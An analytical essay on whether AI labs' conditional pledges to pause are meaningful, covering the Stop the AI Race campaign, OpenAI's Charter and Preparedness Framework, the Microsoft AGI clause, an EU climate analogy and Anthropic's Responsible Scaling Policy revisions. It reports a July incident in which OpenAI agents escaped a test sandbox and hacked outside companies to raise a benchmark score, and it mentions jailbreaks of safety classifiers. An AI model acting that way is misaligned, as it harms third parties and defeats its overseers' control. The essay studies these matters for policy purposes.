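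Tennenholtz extended the idea to any number of players. The shared program contains an agreed action for each player and a punishment for each player who might submit a different program. The punishment holds that player to the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Any outcome that gives every player at least this minimum can then be stable. Kalai and colleagues proved a related theorem for two players who always keep the option of not committing. The theorem also covers agreements where a joint lottery decides which player gives way.

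These results answer the objection that promises which depend on each other are circular and therefore empty, but they do not show how to make a company keep such a promise. A program carries out its instructions automatically, whereas a company's board could rewrite its pledge after the last rival signed. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs and leave open whether anything in real life resembles them.

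Requiring an exact text match is also fragile, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's solutions, which rely on it, "very brittle". If one lab promised to stop work on "frontier models" and another on "more powerful AI", a strict comparison would find no match, even if both meant the same thing. The paper studies programs that run the opponent's program to see how it behaves, so that two programs that act alike count as the same. For companies, the equivalent would be to judge what a rival's pledge would make it do. That is more sensible than comparing wording, but it gives a reluctant lab more room to argue that its rival's promise falls short.

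### The Stop the AI Race campaign

The best-known demand for a pledge that depends on competitors' actions comes from a protest campaign. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted Demis Hassabis to state publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to stop too. Trazzi thought the company could grant this request, and that it was reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about safety.

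The campaign Stop the AI Race later put the same demand to other companies. On the event page for its second San Francisco march, it asked every chief executive to "publicly commit to pausing frontier AI development if every other lab does the same". It cited OpenAI's Charter and sympathetic remarks that Hassabis and Amodei had made at Davos in January 2026. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, expected about 140 people at the first march in March and about 200, from 13 groups, at the second on 11 July.

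The organisers made their demand conditional partly because this made it easier to accept, since no company would have to stop alone. The condition also helped them recruit people such as the writer Robin Sloan, who joined the July march but would have stayed away from a general protest against AI. Sloan (2026), *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, praises the campaign for having an objective that companies could conceivably meet. Trazzi saw the promise as a first step, and exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* quotes him saying, "Once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause… we can enforce this."

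For that plan to work, "does the same" needs a clearer meaning. If it means that every other lab has paused, all the chief executives could sign and keep racing without breaking their word. The campaign would get more from defining it as every other lab having made the promise, with a start date attached, because the last signature would then start the pause.

Trazzi also distinguishes expecting to pause from committing to it. Anthropic's June post, *When AI Builds Itself*, had come close to the campaign's demand in a passage that Sloan quotes. Anthropic wrote that if systems existed to check that others had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Sloan thought the passage reflected the spirit of the demand. But a company that says it expects to pause and then doesn't has only made a bad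 forecast. The statement is useful mainly because it names conditions that outsiders can discuss.

SFist, a San Francisco news site, objected that all the Chinese companies would also have to agree, which it said seemed impossible. Trazzi's July announcement explicitly included China. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubted that the leading chief executives had tried very hard to arrange a pause. She wrote that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI is dangerous, and asked whether they really could not arrange a pause if they jointly decided they wanted one, or get China's leader to talk to them. Her questions leave the companies to explain what they have tried, but they are not evidence that China would agree.

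Some supporters of a pause reject the idea that a conditional promise is the most a lab can make. The argument began in November 2026 after the blogger Scott Alexander criticised calls for companies to stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander as fearing that such calls would make things worse if the race continued anyway. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander as preferring a mutual pause by everyone, including governments, and failing that, a pause among the companies most concerned about safety.

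Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argued that a company could pause training on its own for a limited time. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, move staff to safety research and products, and resume training if no other company paused. Irving also argued that a conditional promise is not always easier to get from a company than a pause, because the company must promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

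The two-lab game gives a rough idea of when such a pause would be worthwhile. A lab that pauses alone for a month scores 2 points less than if it had raced. If the rival then joins, each month of joint pause earns the lab 2 points more than a race would. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the rival joins, multiplied by the length of the joint pause in months, is more than 1. For a ten-month joint pause, the chance must be above 10%. This assumes that a lab can lose a month without lasting harm, which is more plausible for the leader than for a company already behind.

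In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) favours a similar sequence on a larger scale: pause research first to buy time and show China that the offer is serious, then negotiate, and resume only if the talks fail, and then as slowly as possible. If Irving and Lifland are right, a company that offers only a conditional promise is doing less than it reasonably could.

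### A conditional walkout by employees

Under a proposal from May 2026, individual researchers, rather than companies, would pledge to stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers at the frontier labs made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The provisional list of labs was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The proposal was partly inspired by biologists who had agreed to halt their own work on "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

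The plan was to survey researchers about what conditions would persuade them to act, then launch a website to collect pledges and publish a running count for each lab, without naming the lab. Signatories could use the count to see when the walkout was close, and the public could see how many insiders were willing to take a personal risk. Even a low count would be informative, because it would weaken the case for leaving the industry to regulate itself.

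Because the condition is "enough" people, not everyone, one person's refusal would not release the rest. *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that there are many potential signatories, but signing a petition is much safer than walking out. Strikers could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse. Anonymity would protect people until the walkout began, but it would also make signing less risky and so less convincing. The organisers would still need to check that each signatory really worked at a lab.

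The proposal was an early sketch, and its author was not in a position to lead it. It may also be useful only for a short time, because a walkout becomes less effective as AI systems take over more of the research.

Activists already use conditional pledges on a smaller scale. The organisers of a planned march in Washington against superintelligence asked people to promise to come if enough others did. *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* reported 711 pledges. Its author hoped to pass 1,000 and thought people would then start to believe that the march might happen. Mehta (2026), in *You Should Come to The AI Protest*, suggested that AI company employees who feared for their reputations should agree to attend the July march only if their colleagues came too.

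### What words could change before anyone pauses

A promise might matter even if its condition never comes true. Defenders describe several ways this could happen, and each would leave different evidence.

A promise can show rivals and governments that an agreement is possible. In the friendlier version of the game, this means raising a lab's confidence in its rival above two-thirds. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, took the other chief executives' endorsements of Amodei's September essay as a sign that the idea was gaining support. These endorsements are weak evidence that a promise has this effect, because all of the executives had seen the same alarming events that summer and may have reached the same view separately. Much better evidence would be a rival adopting a matching condition and citing the first company's promise as its reason, or a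 survey in which lab staff rated their rivals as more likely to pause after a pledge than before it. For governments, the evidence would be an official proposal that borrows a company's stated condition.

Staff and the public can also hold a company to its own words. Stop the AI Race already quotes the Charter and the Davos remarks for this purpose. Mehta assured lab employees that marching was not disloyal, because their companies had accepted a conditional stop in principle. Pledges give people something to cite, but showing that citing them works would require a decision that went differently because someone inside the company raised the pledge. Meeting minutes, whistleblower testimony or emails from a lawsuit could provide that evidence.

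A written promise makes it easier to notice when a company changes its mind. Stop the AI Race complained that Anthropic had "quietly" dropped its commitment to pause, but the organisers could notice the change only because the earlier text was public. Trazzi presented the march in March as following that decision. Whether such attention deters companies depends on how much it harms them. Evidence of deterrence would include resignations or lost contracts that people explicitly blamed on the reversal, or signs that fear of the reaction had led executives to keep a clause they wanted to delete. If companies drop pledges without consequence, their rivals will notice.

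A company that takes its pledge seriously also has to prepare to keep it by deciding which projects would stop, who would give the order, what staff would do in the meantime and how it would prove to rivals that it had stopped. Dated plans, a budget, a rehearsal or a contract that lets it postpone computing purchases would be evidence of this preparation if they existed before the pledge's condition was met. A cautious company might prepare in the same way without a pledge, so the best test is to compare the company with similar ones that never made one. A company that can show no such preparations years after making its pledge probably does not expect to have to keep it.

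## Can anyone tell when the condition has been met?

A company that has prepared for a pause still won't begin one until someone decides that the condition has been met. Sceptics doubt that this will happen, because many conditions are remote and the company that decides is usually the one that would lose out if the condition were met. OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. It declared that its Astra model had reached the level at which it had promised to halt development. But it did not give that rating to the models that attacked other companies in July, although several outside experts thought it applied. It also dropped from its statement of principles an older promise to help a rival that was close to success.

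### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

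OpenAI later cited this clause as a reason to trust the company. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, lists the clause among the structural features that were supposed to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome. The list also includes a cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI gave up when it restructured in 2025.

In March 2026 critics argued that the condition had already been met and that OpenAI should therefore leave the race. They are right only if some rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, close to AGI, and ahead of OpenAI.

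Anthropic is the most obvious candidate for the value-aligned rival described in OpenAI's Charter. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, largely out of concern about safety, and it published a frontier safety framework before OpenAI did. But it competes as hard as any other AI company and has dropped a promise to pause. The Charter does not explain whether a project's stated values, written policies or conduct should count for most. A generous reader would accept Anthropic as value-aligned, but the Charter leaves that decision to OpenAI, which would lose its business by agreeing.

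For the second step, closeness, the Charter suggests a threshold of a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This means that the forecaster's median date for success is less than two years away. Moving that date from 23 months away to 25 would switch the trigger off, and few people can forecast AGI to within two months. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it, but that statement doesn't include a date.

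It also matters whose success the forecast covers. Suppose three labs are equally likely to build AGI within two years, their chances are independent, and there is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. If *p* is each lab's own chance, then

1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.7, so *p* ≈ 0.33.

A forecaster could therefore be fairly sure that AGI was coming within two years and still think that no single lab had met the trigger. But the labs' chances are not really independent, since they use similar methods and learn from each other. If they would all succeed or fail together, each lab's chance would be 70% and all of them would qualify. Whether a lab meets the suggested trigger can depend on how closely the labs' chances are linked, which the Charter doesn't mention.

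The hardest part of the condition to verify is that a rival is ahead. The clause applies if the other project comes close to AGI "before we do", so a rival that is close does not count if OpenAI is closer. Public rankings compare released models, but the leading companies also have unreleased ones. Only OpenAI knows how good its unreleased models are, so it is hard for an outsider to refute a claim that it is ahead. If two labs had each made this promise and each believed itself slightly ahead, neither would have to help the other.

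The March argument was a fair case that the trigger might be near, but it did not establish that OpenAI had to stop. A reader who gave its three steps chances of 70%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the earlier steps were true, would give the whole argument a 14% chance of being right. OpenAI could have published its own estimates in reply, though the Charter did not require it to.

A month later OpenAI issued a new set of principles without the promise. Theulterior clause closest to it is in the section on resilience in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which says Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is in one way broader than the Charter, because it could apply even if OpenAI were in the lead. But it is an expectation rather than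 a commitment, doesn't specify what would trigger this cooperation, and would not oblige OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

Altman also wrote that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The same document does not mention the Charter or explain why the promise is missing from it. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said that the five principles guided its work. Yet the Charter was still on the company's website in August, with the clause intact and a statement that the Charter "will guide us" throughout AGI's development. OpenAI had neither withdrawn the promise nor repeated it, so besides being unable to tell whether the trigger had occurred, an outsider could not be sure that the company still meant to respond to it. (Whether the Charter has any legal force is a separate matter.)

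### The July attacks and the Critical level

The *Preparedness Framework* has a more detailed trigger, and an incident in July 2026 tested it. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that the agents did this on their own to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased one. Astra was not involved.

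Several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, which would have obliged OpenAI to halt their development. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought OpenAI needed to explain the threshold much better if the attack did not meet it.

Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, believed that on a plain reading the models had reached the Critical level. But he conceded that one of the framework's two cybersecurity tests left room for dispute. It requires working attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the models may not have exploited any of the most severe kind.

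That doubt does not affect the other criterion, a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI's framework lists the use of newly discovered flaws as an example of what makes an operation novel, and the July attack used at least one. The agents also had only a general goal, to do well on a test, and chose their outside targets themselves. But the framework sets no standard for "hardened", so OpenAI could have decided either way whether the targets qualified without contradicting it.

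OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a review with outside advisers, overseen by a board committee, and would publish a technical report. Four days later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had still not confirmed whether the models had reached the Critical level. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. It did not name the unreleased model from the July attack. On 1 September, however, it described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that the unreleased model had never received that rating.

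A similar dispute had arisen in February over a lower threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and critics said the company had failed to add the safeguards its framework required against misalignment, in which a model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown.

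The framework's layout makes both readings possible. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column that describes the risk. The next column lists what OpenAI must do, and it requires safeguards for any large-scale internal use of a High model without mentioning autonomy. Johnson pointed out that the models in the July attack clearly had long-range autonomy, since they had reportedly worked on their own for days, and asked where the safeguards were. So OpenAI's narrow reading had helped it for only five months, but nobody outside the company could have overruled that reading in February.

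Few people inside OpenAI could have told whether the condition had been met, either. The Safety Advisory Group may use "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints its members for one-year terms and can act without it. If the chief executive would rather not find that a model is Critical, the only formal check is the board's power to reverse the decision.

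### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI used a more cautious standard for Astra, restricting work on the model within a day of concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level. It also voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The framework supports acting this early, because its extra safeguards also apply to any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level. OpenAI also treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or techniques may later bring out more capability.

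How much proof a judge demands also depends on who would suffer from a mistake. Suppose a halt costs $2 billion, and a Critical model without proper safeguards would certainly cause $200 billion of damage. (OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars.) A judge who cares about all of the damage should order a halt if

*chance that the model is Critical* > 2 / 200 = 1%.

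If halting costs $2 billion, a company that would bear only $20 billion of the damage, a tenth of the total, halts only if the chance of that damage is above 10%. It could be honest about the evidence and still act too late. "Cannot rule out" suggests a low threshold and "has reached" a higher one, but OpenAI has not put a percentage on either, and the phrases are easy to confuse. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, although OpenAI did not confirm this for another two weeks.

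By then, the date of the formal finding had little effect on the work. OpenAI wrote in its September announcement that it had restarted its paused large training run on 28 August because its new safety and security requirements were in place. Four days after the restart, it announced that Astra was Critical. If OpenAI had waited for certainty before taking any precautions, the announcement would have come after most of the risky work. The trigger was useful because OpenAI gave an early warning, though outsiders still had to take the company's word for when the danger began and when the safeguards were good enough.

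The public has few ways to check whether the condition has been met. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish test results for "major deployments", which does not clearly cover models it uses only internally, such as the unreleased model in the July attack. It brings in outside evaluators when it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing and when outside evaluation is "available and feasible". Employees can request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so they are better placed than the public to notice a questionable rating.

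*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its internal testing team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin independent evaluations of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors who work inside the company can see evidence that outsiders lacked in July, but the 2025 framework gives only OpenAI the power to declare a model Critical.

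### When Microsoft's money depended on the answer

OpenAI accepted an outside judge for a different condition, the arrival of AGI, in a contract that gave Microsoft a reason to insist on one. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The licence would not cover AGI, so the contract needed some way to tell when AGI had arrived. The software developer Simon Willison traced how OpenAI described this limit on its website from 2019 until 2026.

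At first, OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI could have gained by declaring AGI early, because it could then have kept its best technology from Microsoft. Microsoft therefore had good reason not to leave the decision to the board, even if it trusted every member. A safety pledge creates the opposite incentive, since a company that has promised to halt when a model is dangerous loses money by declaring that one is.

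The companies tried to make the trigger more definite. In December 2024, The Information reported that they had agreed to define AGI as a system capable of generating the maximum profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but they are a poor measure of intelligence, since a mediocre system with a huge market might qualify and a brilliant one that OpenAI gave away might not. And because a system only had to be "capable of generating" the profits, people could still disagree about whether it qualified until it had actually made them.

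In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run to 2032 and include models built after AGI. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue. At that rate, if the panel verified AGI a year later, OpenAI would pay Microsoft another $2 billion for every $10 billion of annual revenue, which is easily enough to justify the cost of a panel.

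The panel never had to rule on AGI. In April 2026 the companies amended the contract again so that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 whatever progress its technology made, subject to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. The companies said the change would simplify their partnership and make it more predictable. Even experts define AGI differently, so the companies could not plan around a verdict on it as they could around a date and a cap.

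This history supports the sceptics' complaint about safety pledges. When a wrong answer could have cost Microsoft billions, the parties did not leave the decision to OpenAI's board. The public has a similar interest in whether a model is too dangerous to develop, but it does not negotiate the wording of a company's safety framework. It also cannot rely on a date instead of a technical trigger, as Microsoft eventually did. A date can work for two companies that are only dividing money, but a dangerous model may arrive well before any chosen date.

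### Europe's offer to cut emissions further

The European Union made a well-documented climate pledge that depended partly on what its competitors did. In March 2007, its leaders committed to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 20% from 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30% as part of a global agreement if other developed countries committed to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately, given their responsibilities and capabilities.

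The EU's own emissions cuts were easy to measure because countries already reported their emissions every year. The condition was much vaguer because it depended on how much effort other countries were making. A country that cuts emissions by 20% may be making a greater effort than one that cuts them by 30%, for example if its population is growing or it has already closed its dirtiest plants. In January 2009 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, suggested comparing countries by income per person, emissions per unit of economic output, recent emissions trends and population trends. Negotiators then knew what to compare, but they could still disagree about how much weight to give each measure.

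The Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009 ended without a binding treaty. The United States offered to cut emissions to about 17% below their 2005 level, a cut of only around 4% from 1990. Japan offered a 25% cut from 1990, but only if all major economies joined a fair and effective agreement with ambitious targets. Australia also made its larger cuts depend on what other countries did. Several governments were waiting for each other, much like AI labs that each promise to pause if the rest do.

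The EU had pledged to raise its emissions cut from 20% to 30% if other countries made "comparable" cuts, and it decided for itself whether they had. In May 2010 the Commission concluded that their offers did not meet the condition. It also estimated that by 2020 a 30% cut would cost €81 billion a year, €33 billion more than a 20% cut, so the EU had a financial reason to find the condition unmet. Its conclusion was reasonable, since the American offer was far below 20% on the EU's own scale. If the EU's main rivals had offered 22% or 25%, its judgment would have been much harder for an outsider to check.

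The offer also lacked a useful deadline. Under a 2009 EU law, the Commission had to report on the consequences of the higher target within three months of the EU signing a suitable international agreement. No such agreement was reached, so the three months never began. The EU repeated the offer in 2012, when it accepted a 20% target under the Kyoto Protocol for the years up to 2020, but it never declared the condition satisfied.

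The emissions of the 27 current member states were nevertheless about 31% below their 1990 level in 2020, according to the European Environment Agency. The cut had been about 24% in 2019, and the pandemic explains much of the further drop. Europe exceeded the cut it had conditionally offered without ever being bound by the offer. So if a company later takes a step it promised, that alone does not show that the trigger occurred or that the promise was the reason.

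### What makes a trigger decidable

A trigger is decidable if people who disagree about the company can still agree on whether it has occurred. That requires a measurable quantity, a named outside judge and a deadline for the judge's decision. None of the four promises had all three in a usable form.

| Promise | Measurable quantity | Outside judge | Deadline for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | A probability, but no agreed way to estimate it | None | None |
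| OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity | Test results, combined with undefined terms such as "hardened" | None with power to decide | Before release, but no fixed date during development |
| Microsoft's AGI clause from October 2025 | No public measure of AGI | An expert panel | None, though some rights expired on fixed dates |
| The EU's 30% offer | Emissions, but no agreed measure of "comparable" effort | None | Three months after a treaty that never came |

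The quantity has to track the danger as well as being easy to measure. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI offered a new candidate, a measure called perplexity, in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards as AI becomes more capable. Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, quotes the proposal's two principles in a piece with the same title: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. Downes thought the proposal was a fancy way of saying that there were no limits.

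In its usual sense, perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the *i*th word that actually comes next in a text of *N* words, its perplexity is

exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*].

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score means better prediction. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the calculation, so perplexity is far more precise than "superintelligence". But two companies' scores are comparable only if both companies use the same text, divide it into words or word fragments in the same way, and keep it out of their training data. Further training can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could miss the kind of danger OpenAI faced in July.

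Downes's criticism is too harsh on the principle of requiring safeguards at successive thresholds, which would be a real limit if someone set the thresholds and enforced them. The criticism is fairer when applied to the word "evolving", because a limit that rises whenever a model approaches it would not stop anything. The people whose model is about to reach the limit should therefore not be able to move it.

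An outside judge helps only if it can see the evidence and the company has agreed in advance to accept its decision. The judge must also be independent of the company's rivals, which might welcome any finding that stopped the company. Microsoft and OpenAI's panel is a useful model because the two companies had opposing interests in the verdict. A panel for a safety pledge could include, for instance, a member from a government testing institute, one from an independent evaluator and a scientist chosen by the other two.

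The deadline needs a default rule for what happens if the judge has not decided in time. The company gains from every delay if work continues until there is a decision, but it has a reason to hand over its evidence quickly if work stops. OpenAI came close to stopping work by default when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level, but it did so voluntarily and decided for itself which work to restrict.

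OpenAI could make the Charter's promise much easier to judge by adding a yearly test to it. Every January, a named panel with confidential access to unreleased models would estimate each leading lab's chance of building AGI within two years. If a lab met a published safety standard and the panel put its chance above 50% and above OpenAI's, OpenAI would have 60 days to offer that lab its help. Everyone would know whose estimate counted and when it was due, and OpenAI could no longer let the question lapse by saying nothing. The forecasts might still be wrong, and rivals might refuse the panel access.

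## Does a pledge survive when keeping it becomes costly?

A pledge with a measurable trigger and an independent judge is still weak if the company can rewrite it before the trigger occurs. The longest test of this is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the company published in nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last four and a half months. Anthropic built the safeguards it had promised for dangerous models and activated them when they were due. It also withdrew its promise to pause, having never announced a pause under it.

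### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards, adapted from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Anthropic pledged to pause development and release if it was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

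The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", which would not have included ordinary competition. It would have applied, for example, if "a clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Williams and Freund quote this exception in a footnote to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research institute GovAI.

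Version 2.0, released in October 2024, greatly widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

People still dispute whether the pause promise was ever unconditional. It nearly was for its first year, but after October 2024 it had an escape clause like the one OpenAI adopted in 2025, which is why Williams and Freund call all the old commitments "conditional in principle". But the clause was in a footnote and not in the opening summary, and Anthropic did not correct the many people who thought the promise was binding. Their complaint about how Anthropic presented the promise is therefore fair, even for the period after the clause was added.

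Anthropic loosened other rules in 2024. It had promised a full round of tests at least every three months but extended the interval to six, because the shorter one left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also replaced a fixed sixfold safety buffer between its models and the danger thresholds with a more general estimate, saying the science could not yet support a precise number. Both reasons are plausible, but such amendments are hard to judge from outside because a company may make the same change whether it has learned something or wants looser limits.

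### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could give serious help to someone making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, though it had not established that the model could. Classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations, blocked requests for such help. New security controls made the model's weights harder to steal, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

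This is the clearest case of the policy leading to action. Anthropic could not have released the model under its own rules without these protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and earlier wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments, has emphasised how much effort they took. But the protections were ready on the day of the release, so Anthropic did not have to show that it would hold back a finished model.

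Anthropic also narrowed the security standard eight days before applying it. Until 14 May, the only insiders the standard did not require protection against were the most sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. Anthropic added that few employees could steal a model. That is a weaker reason, because a single thief could make the model available to everyone by publishing its weights. The timing does not prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard, but nobody outside the company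 could check.

Anthropic later discovered that it had not applied the classifiers everywhere. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models over 11 months while the bioweapon classifiers were off. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous customers, so the harm may have been small. Outsiders know about the lapse because Anthropic disclosed it in August 2026, in a type of report it had introduced when it dropped the pause promise.

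### The rewrite of February 2026

The safeguards for the next level would have cost far more. They included protecting model weights from theft by foreign states, roughly the standard that the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4. Anthropic had also promised to publish an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

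On 11 February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) quotes the company as writing that, when it released the previous model, it "knew future models would be close" to its ASL-4 threshold for AI research. Thirteen days later, version 3.0 removed this entry-level researcher threshold. The only remaining threshold for AI research was one that Anthropic had previously used for a more advanced ability, compressing two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

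Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still commits the company to some measures whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. More demanding measures, including Security Level 4, became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" these unilaterally. The policy also dropped the company's promise to pause alone if it could not keep risks acceptable.

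Anthropic's own plan differs most from what it recommends for the industry when it comes to AI that automates AI research. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, do ambitious security research, and systematically test its models for dangerous tendencies. It recommends that developers across the industry show that neither a team backed by a powerful state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic can therefore complete its own plan without showing that the model is safe.

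Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for what it removed. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report describing the dangers of its models, including some it uses only internally, and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify those dangers. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

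That description is accurate, but a plan can still lead to safety work. One goal in Anthropic's roadmap was to find jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system and comparing it with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

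Anthropic's first Risk Report argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Outsiders could see a specific argument and an expert's reasons for rejecting it, which the old pause promise had not given them, but METR's conclusion did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

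### How far the marginal risk argument goes

Anthropic based the rewrite on a form of the marginal risk argument. It wrote that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The strength of this argument depends on what kind of disaster a company fears.

Suppose four companies offer equally dangerous models, and there is a 2% chance that terrorists will use one of them in a catastrophic attack. If the terrorists could use any of the four equally well, one company withdrawing its model does not reduce the risk. Each company can then truthfully say that its model adds no risk, even though the four companies together created the entire 2%.

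Now suppose instead that each company has a 2% chance of losing control of its own model, independently of the others. With three companies, the chance of at least one such disaster is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

If three companies each run an independent 2% risk of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 5.9%. A fourth company with the same risk raises it to 7.8%, adding 1.9 percentage points, almost its entire risk. A rival's carelessness is hardly an excuse for taking that risk, because an accident at one company does not prevent an accident at another.

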